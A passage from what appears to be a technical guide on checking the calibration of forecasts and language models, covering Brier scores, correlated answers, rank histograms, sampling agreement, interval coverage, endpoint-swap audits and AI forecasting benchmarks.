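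Murphy's reliability and resolution terms have the same weakness, because they also square the gaps, which makes them positive. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's resolution on its geometry problems was roughly 0.01, but with 87 problems, five probability bands and the same success rate, a model with no real resolution would score about 0.004 by chance. *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* (Ferro and Fricker, 2012) offers a correction, and *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives approximate standard errors for the terms.

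### Consistency bars and automatic bins

To make reliability diagrams less misleading, the meteorology paper *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006) adds a consistency bar to each point. The bar shows how far the observed frequency could stray if the forecasts were calibrated. To calculate the bars, an analyst takes the stated probabilities as true, simulates outcomes from them many times and records the range of frequencies in each bin. For a bin of 50 answers at 0.8, the 95% bar runs from about 0.69 to 0.91. Bickel and Kim's interval estimates the same range without simulation. To judge ECE, an analyst can calculate it for each simulated record and check whether the real value is higher than nearly all the simulated ones.

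Consistency bars don't determine where the bins should begin and end. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins of equal width and got three very different diagrams. There were only 86 forecasts, so moving a boundary slightly could greatly change a bin's frequency.

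Their own method, CORP, sets the bins from the data. It sorts the cases by stated probability and starts with a separate bin for each distinct value. Whenever a bin has a lower observed frequency than the one before it, CORP merges the two, until the frequencies never fall from one bin to the next. For example, if five answers have stated probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and only those at 0.2 and 0.5 are wrong, CORP merges the right answer at 0.4 with the wrong one at 0.5 into a bin with a frequency of 0.5. For Niamey, CORP put all forecasts between 40% and 81% from a leading European weather model into one bin, and it rained on 48% of those days. Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2024), in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, used CORP to compare thunderstorm forecasts at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology.

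CORP assumes that events given a higher probability never happen less often. That is reasonable for rain, but in the test on guessing an author's age, some language models were more confident when they were wrong. CORP would merge such answers into one flat bin and hide the reversal. Its measure of miscalibration also can't fall below zero, so in a small sample even a perfectly calibrated system scores above zero on average.

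A check also needs fewer cases if the model rounds its confidence. When forecasts take only a few values, such as multiples of 10%, the error in a CORP curve shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many. When forecasts can take any value between 0 and 1, the error shrinks with the cube root, and halving it takes eight times as many.

### The sampling error of the Brier score

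The Brier score needs no bins and has no such bias, but it still varies from sample to sample. For independent cases, its standard error is the standard deviation of the squared errors divided by √n. Bradley, Schwartz and Hashino (2008), in *Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score*, derived an exact expression for the sampling variance and found that for infrequent events it takes a few hundred forecasts to establish that a forecaster has any skill. The manual for the verification software METplus includes the expression in *Appendix D Confidence Intervals*.

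In the earlier worked example of 100 answers, the Brier score was 0.245, against 0.2275 for a constant confidence. The standard error of the 0.245 is 0.027. Pairing the two sets of squared errors answer by answer lowers the standard error of their difference to 0.017, which is still about as large as the difference. So 100 answers are too few to show that the stated confidences were worse than a constant, and showing it with 80% power would take about 710. A specific fault is easier to detect by testing for it directly than by comparing general scores. The overconfidence at 0.9 is clear from the same data, since 35 right answers out of 50 is nearly five standard errors below the expected 45.

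### Correlated answers

All these calculations assume independent outcomes. Successive answers in a conversation are correlated, because a misunderstanding in the first turn can make the later answers wrong too. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would give as much information as the correlated ones.

In the simplest model of a time series, each value has a correlation of r with the one before it, r² with the one before that, and so on. The variance of the mean is then larger than for independent data by a factor of 1 + 2(r + r² + r³ + …) = (1 + r)/(1 − r), so the effective sample size is

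n_eff = n(1 − r)/(1 + r)

With r = 0.5, 300 daily error rates are equivalent to 100 independent ones, and with r = 0.9, to about 16. Wilks (1997) notes in *Resampling Hypothesis Tests for Autocorrelated Fields* that this formula applies only to means. He also warns that estimates of the inflation factor tend to be too low in small samples, so tests raise false alarms too often.

Conversations need a different formula because answers within the same conversation are correlated. If each conversation has m graded answers and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten answers per conversation and a correlation of 0.2, that factor is 2.8, so 1,000 answers from 100 conversations carry about as much information as 357 independent answers, and telling 80% from 90% takes 241 answers instead of 86. Making conversations longer adds little, because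 at ρ = 0.2 a conversation of any length carries no more information than five independent answers.

This formula assumes that all conversations are of equal length and equally correlated. Where they are not, an analyst can calculate a clustered standard error directly from the data:

SE² = (1/n²) Σ_c [ Σ_i (s_{i,c} − s̄) ]²

Here s_{i,c} is the score of answer i in conversation c and s̄ is the overall mean. Within a conversation, deviations in the same direction add up before squaring, so shared errors increase the result.

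### Block bootstrapping and Wilks's results

For most other statistics, including ECE, the bootstrap is easier than a formula. CAWCR's *Confidence intervals for verification scores*, from a guide to forecast verification, describes the procedure. An analyst draws n cases at random from the record, putting each one back before drawing the next, and calculates the score for this sample. After 1,000 repetitions, the confidence interval is the range of the middle 95% of the scores.

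Drawing single cases destroys the correlation between neighbours and makes the interval too narrow, so meteorologists draw whole blocks instead. Wilks illustrates this with a series of 12 values and blocks of four. The nine possible blocks start at values one through nine, and each artificial series is three randomly drawn blocks joined end to end. A block has to be long enough to contain most of the correlation but short compared with the record. Loveday and colleagues set the block length to the square root of the record's length, in time and in both directions on the map.

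For an AI system, the natural block is a whole conversation, or all versions of a question if the test includes several. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* used 30 questions in six paraphrases each for two of its tests, and resampled the 30 questions rather than the 180 paraphrases. Block resampling fails when there are too few blocks. If a faulty update affects every answer for a week, a month of traffic contains only about four independent blocks, however many answers it includes.

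Wilks (2010) found that ignoring serial correlation when computing the Brier score of rain forecasts makes confidence intervals too narrow and p-values too small. Serial correlation has a stronger effect for accurate forecasts and rare events, and it distorts the Brier skill score less than the Brier score. Jarman and Smith (2018), in *Quantifying the predictability of a predictand*, report Wilks's conclusion that 3,000 forecasts are enough to estimate skill with the Brier score, far more than the few hundred that Bradley and colleagues mention.

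Jarman and Smith add that the correlation between successive scores matters, not the correlation between successive outcomes. In one simulation, successive outcomes had a correlation of 0.9, but good one-step forecasts accounted for this pattern, so their scores were uncorrelated. The scores of a constant forecast of the same series had a correlation of 0.81. As a simple test, they recommend comparing the variance of averages of successive scores with the variance after the scores are shuffled. In another simulation, averages of 16 successive scores had a variance of 0.15, against 0.05 after shuffling, so ignoring the order would have overstated the effective sample size threefold.

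Some calibration tests don't need independent outcomes. If each forecast uses everything known so far, its error can't be predicted, even when the weather itself partly can. *Uniform reliability tests for forecasting systems with small lead time* (Bröcker, 2020) uses this property in a test that doesn't group forecasts into bins. The test sorts the forecasts by stated probability, keeps a running total of outcome minus forecast, and divides the largest total (ignoring its sign) by √Σ f(1 − f), where f is the stated probability. A value above about 2.24 is significant at the 5% level. Lai and colleagues use similar mathematics for confidence intervals around average scores. Bröcker's test requires each outcome to be known before the next forecast is made. Daily rain forecasts meet this requirement, but chatbots seldom do, because they give thousands of answers before anyone grades the first.

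### Understated errors in AI evaluations

Miller found that correlation between questions can greatly increase the standard error on common AI tests. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the questions gave about as much information as one-ninth as many independent questions. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test, so no single correction fits every test.

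*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examines uncertainty from choices that evaluators usually make once and then ignore, such as the prompt wording and the grading model. In its applications to safety and political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that accounted for these choices. An evaluator who relies on the ordinary errors overstates the effective sample size by a factor of roughly 4.5 to 11.

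Adding more questions doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the prompt's wording. Suppose rewording the prompt typically shifts measured accuracy by two points. With 10,000 answers at 80% accuracy, the ordinary standard error is 0.4 points, but the real uncertainty is still about two points. In Messing's simulations, ordinary 95% intervals become narrower and contain the true value less often as the number of questions grows.

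Messing's correction accounts for how the score might change with other reasonable prompts and judges. For evaluators who care only about one fixed panel of judges, his intervals are too wide, containing the true value 99% to 100% of the time. Drift detection is often narrow in the same way. If the operator uses the same prompt and judge in March and June, much of their effect cancels out in the comparison, though the judge's errors still increase the number of answers needed.

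The best way to use a fixed number of model calls also depends on the test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge scored without an AI judge, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of using the same number of calls on new questions first and then on new prompts.

### The cost of many subgroups

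Splitting a record by task, language or type of user creates more chances for a false alarm. Valentin notes that ten independent tests at the 5% level have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of producing at least one false alarm in a perfectly calibrated system. Repeating one test every day also makes a false alarm more likely.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests. With ten groups, each test has to meet a 0.5% level, and telling 80% from 90% takes 139 answers per group instead of 86. Splitting the answers into ten groups raises the total needed from 86 to 860, and the correction raises it further to 1,390. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that applies either Holm's method, a less wasteful version of Bonferroni's, or the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among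 all alarms. The library counts every comparison the user could have made, because reporting only the striking ones would defeat the correction.

Whether to test tasks separately or pool them depends on where the fault is likely to be. Suppose a system handles seven equally common tasks and states 90% confidence in every answer, but is right only 80% of the time on one task and 90% on the others. Across all tasks, accuracy is 1.4 points below stated confidence, and detecting that gap takes about 3,600 answers. Testing the seven tasks separately with a Bonferroni correction takes 131 answers per task, or 917 in all. If accuracy were 80% on all seven tasks, the pooled test would need only 86 answers.

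*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a real case in which the shift was concentrated in a few dimensions. In a preliminary run covering seven dimensions of alignment, two shifted clearly but the overall score did not move. Testing the two largest shifts on the same answers used to pick them out of the seven would have exaggerated the evidence. The author therefore wrote new questions for those two dimensions and reported results only from the new questions.

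## Weather ensembles and repeated samples from a language model

The checks so far suit events that either happen or don't. For a quantity such as temperature or sales, a check has to cover the whole range of values that a forecast allows for, and meteorologists have developed one for ensembles. An ensemble is a set of runs of a weather model, each starting from a slightly different estimate of the atmosphere's current state. Nobody can measure that state exactly, and small initial differences can grow into large ones within days. The closer together the runs end up, the more confident the forecast. If seven runs in ten produce rain, a forecaster can state a 70% chance.

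The spread itself may be wrong. Camporeale, Chu and colleagues (2018) point out in *On the generation of probabilistic forecasts from deterministic models* that any error in the assumed distribution of the inputs carries through to the distribution of the results. As with rain percentages, detecting a wrong spread takes many outcomes.

### Building a rank histogram

Suppose an ensemble of four runs forecasts the noon temperature. Each day, a forecaster sorts the four values and notes where the observed temperature falls among them. Rank 1 means the observed temperature was lower than all four values, and rank 5 means it was higher than all of them.

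| Day | Four runs, sorted (°C) | Observed (°C) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17, 18, 20, 21 | 19 | 3 |
| 2 | 14, 16, 17, 19 | 13 | 1 |
| 3 | 18, 19, 21, 22 | 24 | 5 |
| 4 | 20, 22, 23, 25 | 21 | 2 |
| 5 | 16, 18, 19, 20 | 23 | 5 |

If the ensemble is reliable, the observation behaves like a fifth run, and all five ranks are equally likely. After 100 days, each rank should have come up about 20 times. A bar chart of these counts, called a rank histogram, is roughly flat for a reliable ensemble. With m runs, the observation should fall within their range on (m − 1)/(m + 1) of days, which is 60% for four runs and 90% for 19. Even a reliable four-run ensemble therefore misses the observation on 40% of days, so the three misses in the table mean little.

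The shape of an uneven histogram indicates what is wrong. These are invented counts for 100 days:

| Shape | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Rank 5 | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 32 | 14 | 8 | 14 | 32 | Too little spread (overconfidence) |
| Dome | 8 | 24 | 36 | 24 | 8 | Too much spread (underconfidence) |
| Slope | 34 | 26 | 20 | 13 | 7 | Bias: the runs are too warm |

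*A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (November 2026) found that a conventional ensemble based on physical equations had too much spread, most clearly in the height of a pressure surface in the middle atmosphere. A group of AI climate models had too little spread, most clearly in air temperature near the ground, though their error was smaller. Over a shorter test period, the AI models again had too little spread in all three variables, but the sample was too small for the result to be significant.

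Some forecasts give a full probability distribution instead of separate runs. In that case, the probability integral transform (PIT) replaces the rank. It is the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the one that occurred:

u = F(y)

Here F is the forecast's cumulative distribution and y is the outcome. If a forecast gave a 97% chance to temperatures of 24°C or less and the temperature was 24°C, then u = 0.97. Over many calibrated forecasts, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its histogram can be read like a rank histogram. The PIT also shows how often intervals contain the outcome, because the outcome lies inside the central 90% interval exactly when u is between 0.05 and 0.95. A U-shaped histogram therefore means the intervals contain the outcome too rarely.

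### Errors that cancel out

A flat histogram is not proof of reliability. Hamill (2001), in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, warned that unreliable ensembles can produce one too. Suppose the four runs are too warm in winter and too cold in summer:

| Season | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Rank 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 30 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
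| Summer | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Both | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The remedy is to draw a separate histogram for each season. Larger opposite biases would produce a U-shaped histogram when the seasons are pooled, and a forecaster who responded by widening the spread would leave the biases uncorrected. Hamill also cautions that errors in the observations distort the histogram's shape. A faulty thermometer scatters readings outside the range of the runs, and wrong reference answers in an AI test could distort the histogram in the same way.

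Valentin recommends splitting cases by the forecast's stated uncertainty, typically into three to ten groups. This exposes a system that is overconfident when its stated uncertainty is low and underconfident when it is high. It may miss the seasonal bias above, so an analyst may need to split the record in several ways. Each split should use only information available before the outcome. For example, selecting days that turned out hot will produce too many high ranks even for a perfect ensemble.

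### How many cases a flatness test needs

The usual test of flatness is the chi-square test, which compares the count Oᵢ in each of k bins with the n/k expected from n cases:

χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − n/k)² / (n/k)

With ten bins, a chi-squared value above 16.9 is significant at the 5% level. Heinrich (2020), in *On the number of bins in a rank histogram*, used a mildly U-shaped histogram and a mildly sloped one as test cases. With the U shape, a 90% interval would contain the outcome about 86% of the time. Detecting the U shape with 80% power takes about 330 cases, and detecting the slope, whose density doubles from one end to the other, takes about 430. A check of only the middle half of the forecast distribution, which contains 41% of outcomes in the U shape instead of 50%, needs about 220 cases to detect the U shape. This check would miss the slope, which leaves the share in the middle half unchanged.

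Judging the shape by eye is risky with fewer cases. Heinrich asked more than 15 statisticians to label 432 histograms as uniform or not, and found a simple rule that matched four fifths of their answers. According to that rule, someone looking at a nine-bin histogram of 100 cases from a perfect ensemble would wrongly reject it about a third of the time. Using five bins would reduce this to about 5%. Three bins are enough to show a U, a dome or a slope, but two can't show an error in spread.

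These numbers assume independent cases, so Hamill advises testing only cases that are far enough apart in time and space. If membership in each bin has a correlation of 0.5 from one day to the next, and that correlation fades as described earlier, the number of cases needed rises from 330 to about 990. *Rank Histograms and Correlations* (2010) reports that correlation between the ensemble members also affects the histogram.

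The problem gets worse at longer lead times. When a forecaster issues a forecast each day for five days ahead, the outcomes of the previous four forecasts are still unknown, so one unexpected front can spoil several forecasts in a row. Even an ideal forecaster's errors are then correlated, which is why Bröcker expects tests at longer lead times to need further assumptions.

### Agreement between a model's answers

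A language model can also produce a kind of ensemble. If its word choice includes some randomness, an operator can ask the same question 50 times and get a spread of answers. Most answers in words have no natural order, so a rank histogram doesn't work for them. Instead, the share of samples that agree can serve as a confidence score, and a reliability diagram can show whether that score is calibrated.

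The two kinds of spread have different causes, though. Weather runs differ because they start from different conditions, which reflect uncertainty about the atmosphere. A language model's samples use the same question and weights, and differ only through random choices of words. If training has given the model a false belief about who won a boxing match, most samples may repeat it. Weather runs also share their model's flaws, and Heinrich quotes Wilks's remark that forecasters most often encounter ensembles with too little spread.

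There is still reason to expect agreement to carry information. Suppose a model gives 70% of its probability to one answer on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability to other answers would lower its prediction error, which basic training rewards. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) studied models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. As this argument predicts, agreement was well calibrated in models that had only had basic training and that answered directly. It was not reliably calibrated after assistant training, or when the models reasoned step by step before answering. Deployed systems have usually had assistant training, and they often reason step by step as well.

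*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how often repeated samples from assistant models give the same answer, and how often the majority answer is right. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course drew 265,000 samples, 50 per question, on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. Agreement was higher on questions where the majority answer was right, but the rank correlation between agreement and correctness was only 0.20 to 0.59. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Samples from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less often, but the model was about as accurate.

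Nobody had recorded which versions of the models the participants used, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions. Both models were right 48% of the time, but average agreement was 0.89 for GPT-4.1 and 0.82 for the smaller model. GPT-4.1 is now old, but an exploratory check on Claude models up to Opus 4.7 found the same overconfidence in the strongest one. GPT and the two smaller Claude models also chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain, so asking a second company's model is not a fully independent check.

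Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated the effect of reasoning by switching it on and off in two sizes of the open model Qwen3, leaving the weights unchanged. The measure was the probability that two wrong answers to the same question are identical:

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number that give the particular answer a. If a model gives four wrong answers and three are the same, C is (3 × 2)/(4 × 3) = 0.5. Reasoning raised C in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on a mathematics test. But it also made the models more accurate, and the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. Taking the majority answer therefore remained about as useful as before, relative to the room for improvement,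 but the remaining errors are harder to catch by looking for disagreement.

Other studies also found that agreement between samples is a real but limited sign that an answer is right. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) found that, in a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had more agreement about 61% to 85% of the time. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), all three extra samples supported the wrong answer for four of nine wrong trivia answers from a DeepSeek model and two of eight from Claude Sonnet. These counts are tiny, but *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found more generally that repeated identical errors stay as common or become more common as models get larger. High agreement can help an operator decide which answers to check first, but the operator should not treat it as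 a probability of being right unless graded outcomes support that.

### Stated intervals that are too narrow

Numerical answers allow a closer comparison with weather forecasts. An operator can ask a model for ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time, then measure their coverage, which is the share that do. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 forecasting questions about quantities such as the annual shortfall in silver supply. The models could search a collection of news articles. None reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, GPT-5.4 reached 75.3%, and DeepSeek v3.2 came last with 61.5%. The tails of a PIT histogram that should hold 10% of the outcomes would therefore hold between 21% and 39%, depending on the model.

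The pooled figures average over large differences between questions. Most models' intervals covered more than 80% of values between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of values above 100,000. All the models gave relatively wider intervals when their estimates were further off, so the widths give some indication of the error, even though the intervals are too narrow.

Coverage alone is easy to game with very wide intervals, such as zero to a trillion. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore also used the Winkler interval score, which is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. Lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside. If the outcome is 22, the interval from 10 to 20 scores 10 + 20 × 2 = 50, while the interval from 5 to 25 scores 20. The score is proper, like the Brier score, and they applied it to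 logarithms so that questions with huge numbers wouldn't dominate the average.

Coverage was much worse in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026). Eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, estimated population statistics such as the share of Americans with a given health condition. Their 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. More reasoning effort did not consistently improve coverage. The wording may explain part of the shortfall, because at least one sample question requested a "95% confidence interval" around a percentage. That phrase could be read as the survey's sampling error, which is usually much smaller than a model's uncertainty about the figure.

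Asking a language model for a higher confidence level doesn't necessarily make its intervals contain the answer much more often. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested small and now outdated models on rough estimates, such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. GPT-4o mini's intervals contained the answer 63% of the time when it was asked for 90% confidence and 64% of the time when it was asked for 99%.

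Recalibration works for intervals as well as for stated probabilities. Hobor and colleagues set aside 30% of the answers and divided each error by the width of the stated interval. They took a high percentile of these ratios and multiplied the width of each remaining interval by it to get a new margin on either side of the estimate. If the percentile is 1.5, an estimate of 25 with an interval from 20 to 30 becomes 25 ± 15. This method, a form of conformal prediction, brought coverage close to 95% in most groups. But each group had at most about 30 answers set aside. With 30, the required percentile is the largest ratio, so a single bad estimate can make every interval very wide. Like any recalibration, the method also stops working if the system drifts.

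### Comparing an endpoint with a trusted copy

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reuses the rank histogram almost unchanged to detect a swapped model. A provider who promises a certain open model may save money by serving a quantized version, which stores the weights with fewer bits, or may add hidden instructions. The test treats answers from a trusted local copy as the ensemble and the answer from the endpoint (one model as served by one provider at one address) as the observation. If all the answers come from the same model, the endpoint's answer is equally likely to have any rank. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answer to the question.

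The test has four steps:

1. The auditor takes 100 ordinary user prompts, sends each to the endpoint once and runs each on the local copy 100 times. Answers stop after 30 tokens (words or parts of words).
2. The local copy scores every answer. At each position, it ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely and notes the rank of the one that the answer used. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so predictable text scores close to zero.
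3. For each prompt, the auditor finds the share of the 100 local scores that lie below the endpoint's score, breaking ties at random. This gives a value r between 0 and 1.
4. A Cramér–von Mises test checks whether the 100 values are spread evenly. It sorts them and adds up their squared distances from evenly spaced points:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

The auditor raises an alarm if a value this large would occur less than 5% of the time by chance. The test takes 100 paid calls to the endpoint and 10,000 free runs on the local copy. The prompts look like normal traffic, which makes it harder for a dishonest provider to recognise an audit and send those prompts to the genuine model.

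A provider could also swap the model on only some requests. Zhu and colleagues therefore varied the swapped share from none to all and averaged statistical power over that range. Even a very good test scores below 1 on this measure, because it can't detect a tiny share.

| Change to the model | Average power |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to ignore safety rules (six cases) | 0.86 to 0.90 |
| 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 3B | 0.64 |
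| 4-bit version of Mistral 7B | 0.59 |
| 4-bit version of Gemma 2 9B | 0.39 |
| 8-bit version of Llama 3.2 3B | 0.13 |
| 8-bit versions of Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B | 0.05 |

The last figure is no better than the false alarm rate, so the test could not detect these lighter changes with 100 prompts. It did detect a single pass of further training on just 500 examples.

On live services, the rank test flagged Llama 3.2 3B in 96% of trials at one provider and 99% at another. An older test that compares the text character by character flagged Mistral 7B at Hugging Face in every trial, while the rank test flagged it in only 19%. The cause was a missing space at the start of each answer, and restoring the space reduced the older test's rate to 21%.

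An alarm shows only that the endpoint differs from the copy, and its answers may be no worse. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same Llama model on a different type of graphics chip, the test raised an alarm in 9.4% of trials, somewhat more than the intended 5%. With many more prompts, harmless numerical differences might trigger the alarm regularly, so a larger audit would need a tolerance for small differences. Hamill's warning applies here too, because an endpoint whose answers became more predictable on some topics and less so on others could still produce a flat histogram. Separate tests for code, mathematics and conversation would reduce that risk.

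The researchers have not tested the method against a provider who knows exactly how it works. It also requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as Claude or GPT, though their providers could use it to check their own endpoints.

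## Language models that forecast world events

Forecasts of world events have most of what makes rain forecasts easy to check. The model gives a probability, the question defines the event, and the outcome eventually becomes known. The forecasts lack only a steady stream of similar cases, because one question may be about a chess rating and the next about a central bank.

### ForecastBench and expert humans

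Each round of ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters, has 500 questions. Half are made by filling in templates with data series such as share prices, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. For each market question, forecasters see the market's price from ten days before their answers are due. The human baseline is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, who answered one round in July 2024.

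The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported in October 2025 that the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with the superforecasters' 0.081, and projected parity for late 2026. Parity probably came a little earlier. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 while the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasting services, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

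Results from the forecasting platform Metaculus also suggest that AI and human forecasters are nearly equal. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.94). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus tournament in August 2026. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concludes that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, but not necessarily on conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash.

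The market price that ForecastBench shows to everyone is a harder standard. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with it and found that 442 did significantly worse than they would have by repeating the price. After a correction for multiple tests, none did significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, with Brier scores 0.022 and 0.017 better than the price. On the benchmark's index, where answering 50% every time scores 50 points, ForecastBench's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9, so a respectable score on these questions may come mostly from the price rather than the model's own judgment.

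### The AIA Forecaster and the square root of three

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that found and corrected systematic hedging in numerical forecasts. It works in three steps:

1. Ten agents, all running OpenAI's o3, separately search the news and each state a probability.
2. A supervisor agent looks for disagreements among them and runs further searches to settle them.
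3. A formula moves the resulting probability away from 0.5.

The raw forecasts clustered away from 0 and 1. In one example, o3 gave a 98% chance that the swimmer César Cielo would still hold a world record a month later, then lowered its answer to 97% as a hedge. A forecaster with little evidence should stay near the base rate, so clustering alone isn't a fault. Showing that it was excessive requires making the forecasts more extreme and checking whether a proper score improves.

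The formula multiplies the log odds by a constant:

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = √3 · log(p / (1 − p))

Multiplying the log odds by √3 changes a forecast of 0.6 to 0.67 and one of 0.8 to 0.92, and leaves 0.5 unchanged. This is a special case of Platt scaling, which usually fits both a multiplier and a shift to past outcomes by logistic regression. Forecasters call the adjustment extremizing when the multiplier is above 1. Alur and colleagues took √3 from earlier theoretical work on combining experts' forecasts, to avoid overfitting a multiplier to their test questions.

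On 498 ForecastBench questions, a single agent's forecast had a Brier score of 0.1182 and the average of ten had 0.1140. The correction reduced this to 0.1076, a bigger improvement than averaging gave. The paper also reports 0.1076 for the complete system, so the supervisor may account for a small part of the improvement. The superforecasters' median scored 0.1110, which was not significantly different from 0.1076. Prompting the model to hedge less was largely ineffective.

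Alur and colleagues also fitted the multiplier to data. The Brier score was 0.1071 when they fitted it on the same benchmark, leaving out the question being scored, and 0.1104 when they fitted it on an older collection of questions, so about half of the gain disappeared. Operators should expect a correction fitted on one set of questions to work less well on another.

If √3 is the right multiplier, events forecast at 60% happen about 67% of the time. Detecting that gap takes about 390 resolved questions, by the earlier formula for testing one stated probability. For events forecast at 80%, the gap is wider and about 76 questions are enough.

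### Hedging that comes from averaging

Alur and colleagues suspect that models learn to hedge when developers train them on human ratings. But averaging forecasts also produces hedging, even if each forecast is well calibrated. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that triples the odds of the event. Each forecasts 75%, so their average is also 75%. Someone with both pieces of evidence would triple the odds twice, getting 9 to 1, or 90%. Multiplying the log odds of the average by √3 raises the forecast to 87%.

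Random error has a similar effect near 0% and 100%. If an event is nearly certain, a forecast with random error can fall far below the true probability but only slightly above it. For example, nine forecasts of 98% and one of 50% average about 93%.

The superforecasters had no chatbot training, yet their median forecasts improved most with a multiplier of 1.72, almost exactly √3. Pooling separate judgments could therefore explain a correction of this size by itself. The best multiplier for the AI system was larger, at 2.27, even though ten runs of one model share much of their evidence and should be affected less by pooling than a group of people. This result and the swimming example suggest that the model itself hedges somewhat. The paper gives no margin of error for either multiplier, and it doesn't report the best multiplier for single forecasts, which would separate the effect of pooling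 from the model's own hedging.

### When the correction makes forecasts worse

Extremizing moves a forecast away from 0.5 even when the forecast is on the wrong side. If the model forecasts 40% and the event happens, the correction lowers the forecast to 33% and raises the squared error from 0.36 to 0.45. When an event happens after a forecast of 60%, the correction reduces the squared error by a smaller amount, from 0.16 to 0.11.

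| Raw forecast | Corrected | Change in squared error if the event happens | If it does not | Frequency needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.669 | −0.050 | +0.087 | 63.4% |
| 0.80 | 0.917 | −0.033 | +0.201 | 85.8% |
| 0.95 | 0.994 | −0.002 | +0.085 | 97.2% |

The break-even frequency is halfway between the raw and corrected forecasts. If events given 80% happen 80% of the time, the correction makes the forecasts worse. It helps only if those events happen more than 86% of the time. Near 0% and 100%, the correction can improve a forecast only slightly but can make it much worse. Alur and colleagues found the largest improvements among raw forecasts of 20% to 40% and 60% to 80%.

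### Predicting whether cancer trials finish

Other models and questions need different corrections. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) gave four models the records of 675 late-stage cancer trials and asked how likely each trial was to run to completion. The actual completion rate was 75.4%. Fezzi then fitted Platt scaling on one half of the trials and tested it on the other.

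| Model | Mean forecast | Brier score | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.658 | 0.101 | 0.091 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.714 | 0.129 | 0.123 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.694 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.673 | 0.223 | 0.148 |

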